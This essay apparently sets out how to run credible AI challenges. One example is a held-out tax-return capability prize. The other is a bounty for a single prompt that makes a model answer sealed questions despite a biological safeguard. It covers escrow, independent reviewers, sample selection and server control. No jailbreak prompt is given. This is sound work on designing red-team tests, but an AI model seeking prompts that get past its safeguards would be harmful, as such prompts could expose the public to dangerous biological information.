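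The challenger should also publish its refusals. Entries such as "Application 17, refused on 3 May because the applicant works for the company" protect applicants' privacy and let readers see how often the challenger uses each reason. If the challenger refused four of 40 applicants, it should report that in the final announcement. A refusal shouldn't use up one of the applicant's attempts.

If places are limited, the challenger can draw lots among the qualified applicants. With ten places for the 40 teams in the example, there is a 70% chance that at least one of the four strong teams gets in. A challenger that picked the ten itself could leave out all four. But a lottery can leave out the best system, so in a capability challenge it is better to give the places to the highest scorers on a public practice test.

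### A capability prize with a held-out test

Suppose a challenger doubts that AI can prepare tax returns for small businesses. It offers $100,000 for a good enough score on a held-out test, meaning one whose questions stay hidden from entrants and model developers until the test begins. The rules might read:

> The $100,000 prize, held in escrow, goes to the system that calculates the correct tax in the most cases out of 100, provided it gets at least 80 right. Tied systems split the prize. The challenger has written 120 cases, including 20 spares, and has published the protocol and a hash of the cases, the answers and the scoring program. The testing company named in these rules runs each system once in the week of 7 June 2027, scores it with the program, replaces faulty cases and rules on technical failures. Anyone may register by 30 April if their system gets at least 60 of the 100 public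 practice cases right. The challenger may refuse only applicants who have seen the hidden cases or whom the law forbids it to pay, and must give its reason in writing within 14 days. Once registration opens, nobody may change these rules or cancel the challenge. If the challenger suspects a leak, it may postpone the test once, by up to 60 days, and write new cases. The escrow holder pays when the testing company certifies the result. The testing company publishes every score and refusal within 14 days of the test.

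The challenger keeps three decisions: writing the cases, replacing them after a suspected leak, and refusing applicants. It has given up running the test, scoring it, ruling on exceptions, releasing the money and publishing the result. It fixed the protocol before anyone registered. It also chose the testing company, but entrants can look into that company's record before they sign up.

Writing the cases gives the challenger the most influence. Suppose it drafts 400 cases, tries them on the best current system, and keeps only the 120 that the system gets wrong as the hidden set. By June, a better system can solve 340 of the original 400, including all 280 that the older system solved. It would score about 85% on a typical set and probably win the prize, but it would solve only 60 of the 120 hidden cases, or 50%. This would happen even if the hash matched, the answers were correct, and the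 testing company did nothing wrong.

The challenger could give up this decision by paying independent accountants to write the cases. If each case takes two hours to write and one hour to check, at $100 an hour, 120 cases would cost $36,000. A random sample of an accounting firm's past returns, with the names removed, might be cheaper, though somebody would still have to check the answers.

Letting the challenger write new cases after a suspected leak is worse in one respect, because by then the challenger knows which systems have registered. The same accountants could supply a sealed spare set for another $36,000, and the testing company could decide whether there had been a leak. The testing company could also decide on refusals for about $3,000, assuming 30 applications at an hour each.

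Removing all three would therefore cost $75,000, or three-quarters of the prize. On a smaller budget, the challenger should pay for the first set of cases and for the outside decision on refusals. It could then give up the right to write new cases. Under this agreement, if the testing company confirmed a leak, the company would call off the test and the challenger would refund the entrants' costs up to a stated limit.

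### A safeguard bounty with secret evidence

A company that tests a biological safeguard can't give up as much. Its rules might read:

> The $50,000 prize is in escrow. It goes to the first person who submits one prompt that gets the registered version of our system to answer all five sealed questions in at least five of ten clean chats. We chose the questions, and the reviewer named in these rules holds a copy. We answer applications within 21 days and may refuse only people who fail an identity check, lack relevant training or work for us. The reviewer runs each entry on our servers, grades the answers, rules on technical failures and signs the certificate that releases the prize. We may suspend testing if a finding endangers the public, but entries sent before the suspension still count. We may not otherwise change or cancel the bounty before its closing date. Entrants may say that they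 took part and whether they won. Only we, the reviewer and an arbitrator may see their prompts and the answers. At the end, the reviewer publishes the numbers of applicants, refusals, entries and wins.

The outside reviewer takes over scoring and decisions about exceptions, and the escrow holder pays without needing the company's approval. But the company still controls admission, the questions, the servers, suspension and access to the evidence.

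The weakest phrase in these rules is "lack relevant training", because the company could use it to refuse a skilled amateur. A better rule would accept a biology degree, two years of professional security testing or a strong result in an earlier public contest. If an outside officer spent half an hour on each of 200 applications at $100 an hour, it would cost $10,000. The company may remain legally responsible for the people it admits, so it would probably insist on a right to veto applicants for stated legal reasons. The reviewer could publish the number of vetoes.

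The company knows which subjects its filter handles best and could choose questions on those subjects. It could instead propose 50 questions and let the reviewer draw five at random. This would take only a few hours, but the company could still fill the list with easy subjects. If the reviewer wrote the questions, the company couldn't choose the subjects. That would cost $8,000, for 40 hours at $200 an hour, and the reviewer would also have to keep more dangerous material safe.

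Spending money probably can't end the company's control of the servers, because the reviewer would need a copy of the model. The reviewer could run the entries from ordinary, unidentifiable accounts so that the company couldn't apply a stricter filter to the test. But the company would then have to leave its public service unchanged while the bounty was open, even if somebody found a dangerous weakness.

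A separate test copy would solve that problem. The company could repair the public service at once and leave the test copy as it was, so it would seldom need to suspend testing. It would need extra computing power to run the second system. The company would also know that everyone using the copy was a tester, so the reviewer would lose the protection of anonymous accounts. The separate copy is still the better choice for a dangerous subject. The reviewer can check for a stricter filter by sending the same harmless questions to both systems and comparing how often each refuses.

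Publishing the evidence would be too dangerous, but the company could agree to let a second expert regrade a sample of entries in private. Regrading 40 entries at half an hour each would take 20 hours and cost $4,000 at $200 an hour. The sample should include rejected entries, because an entrant whose prompt the reviewer wrongly rejected can't ask the public to look at it.
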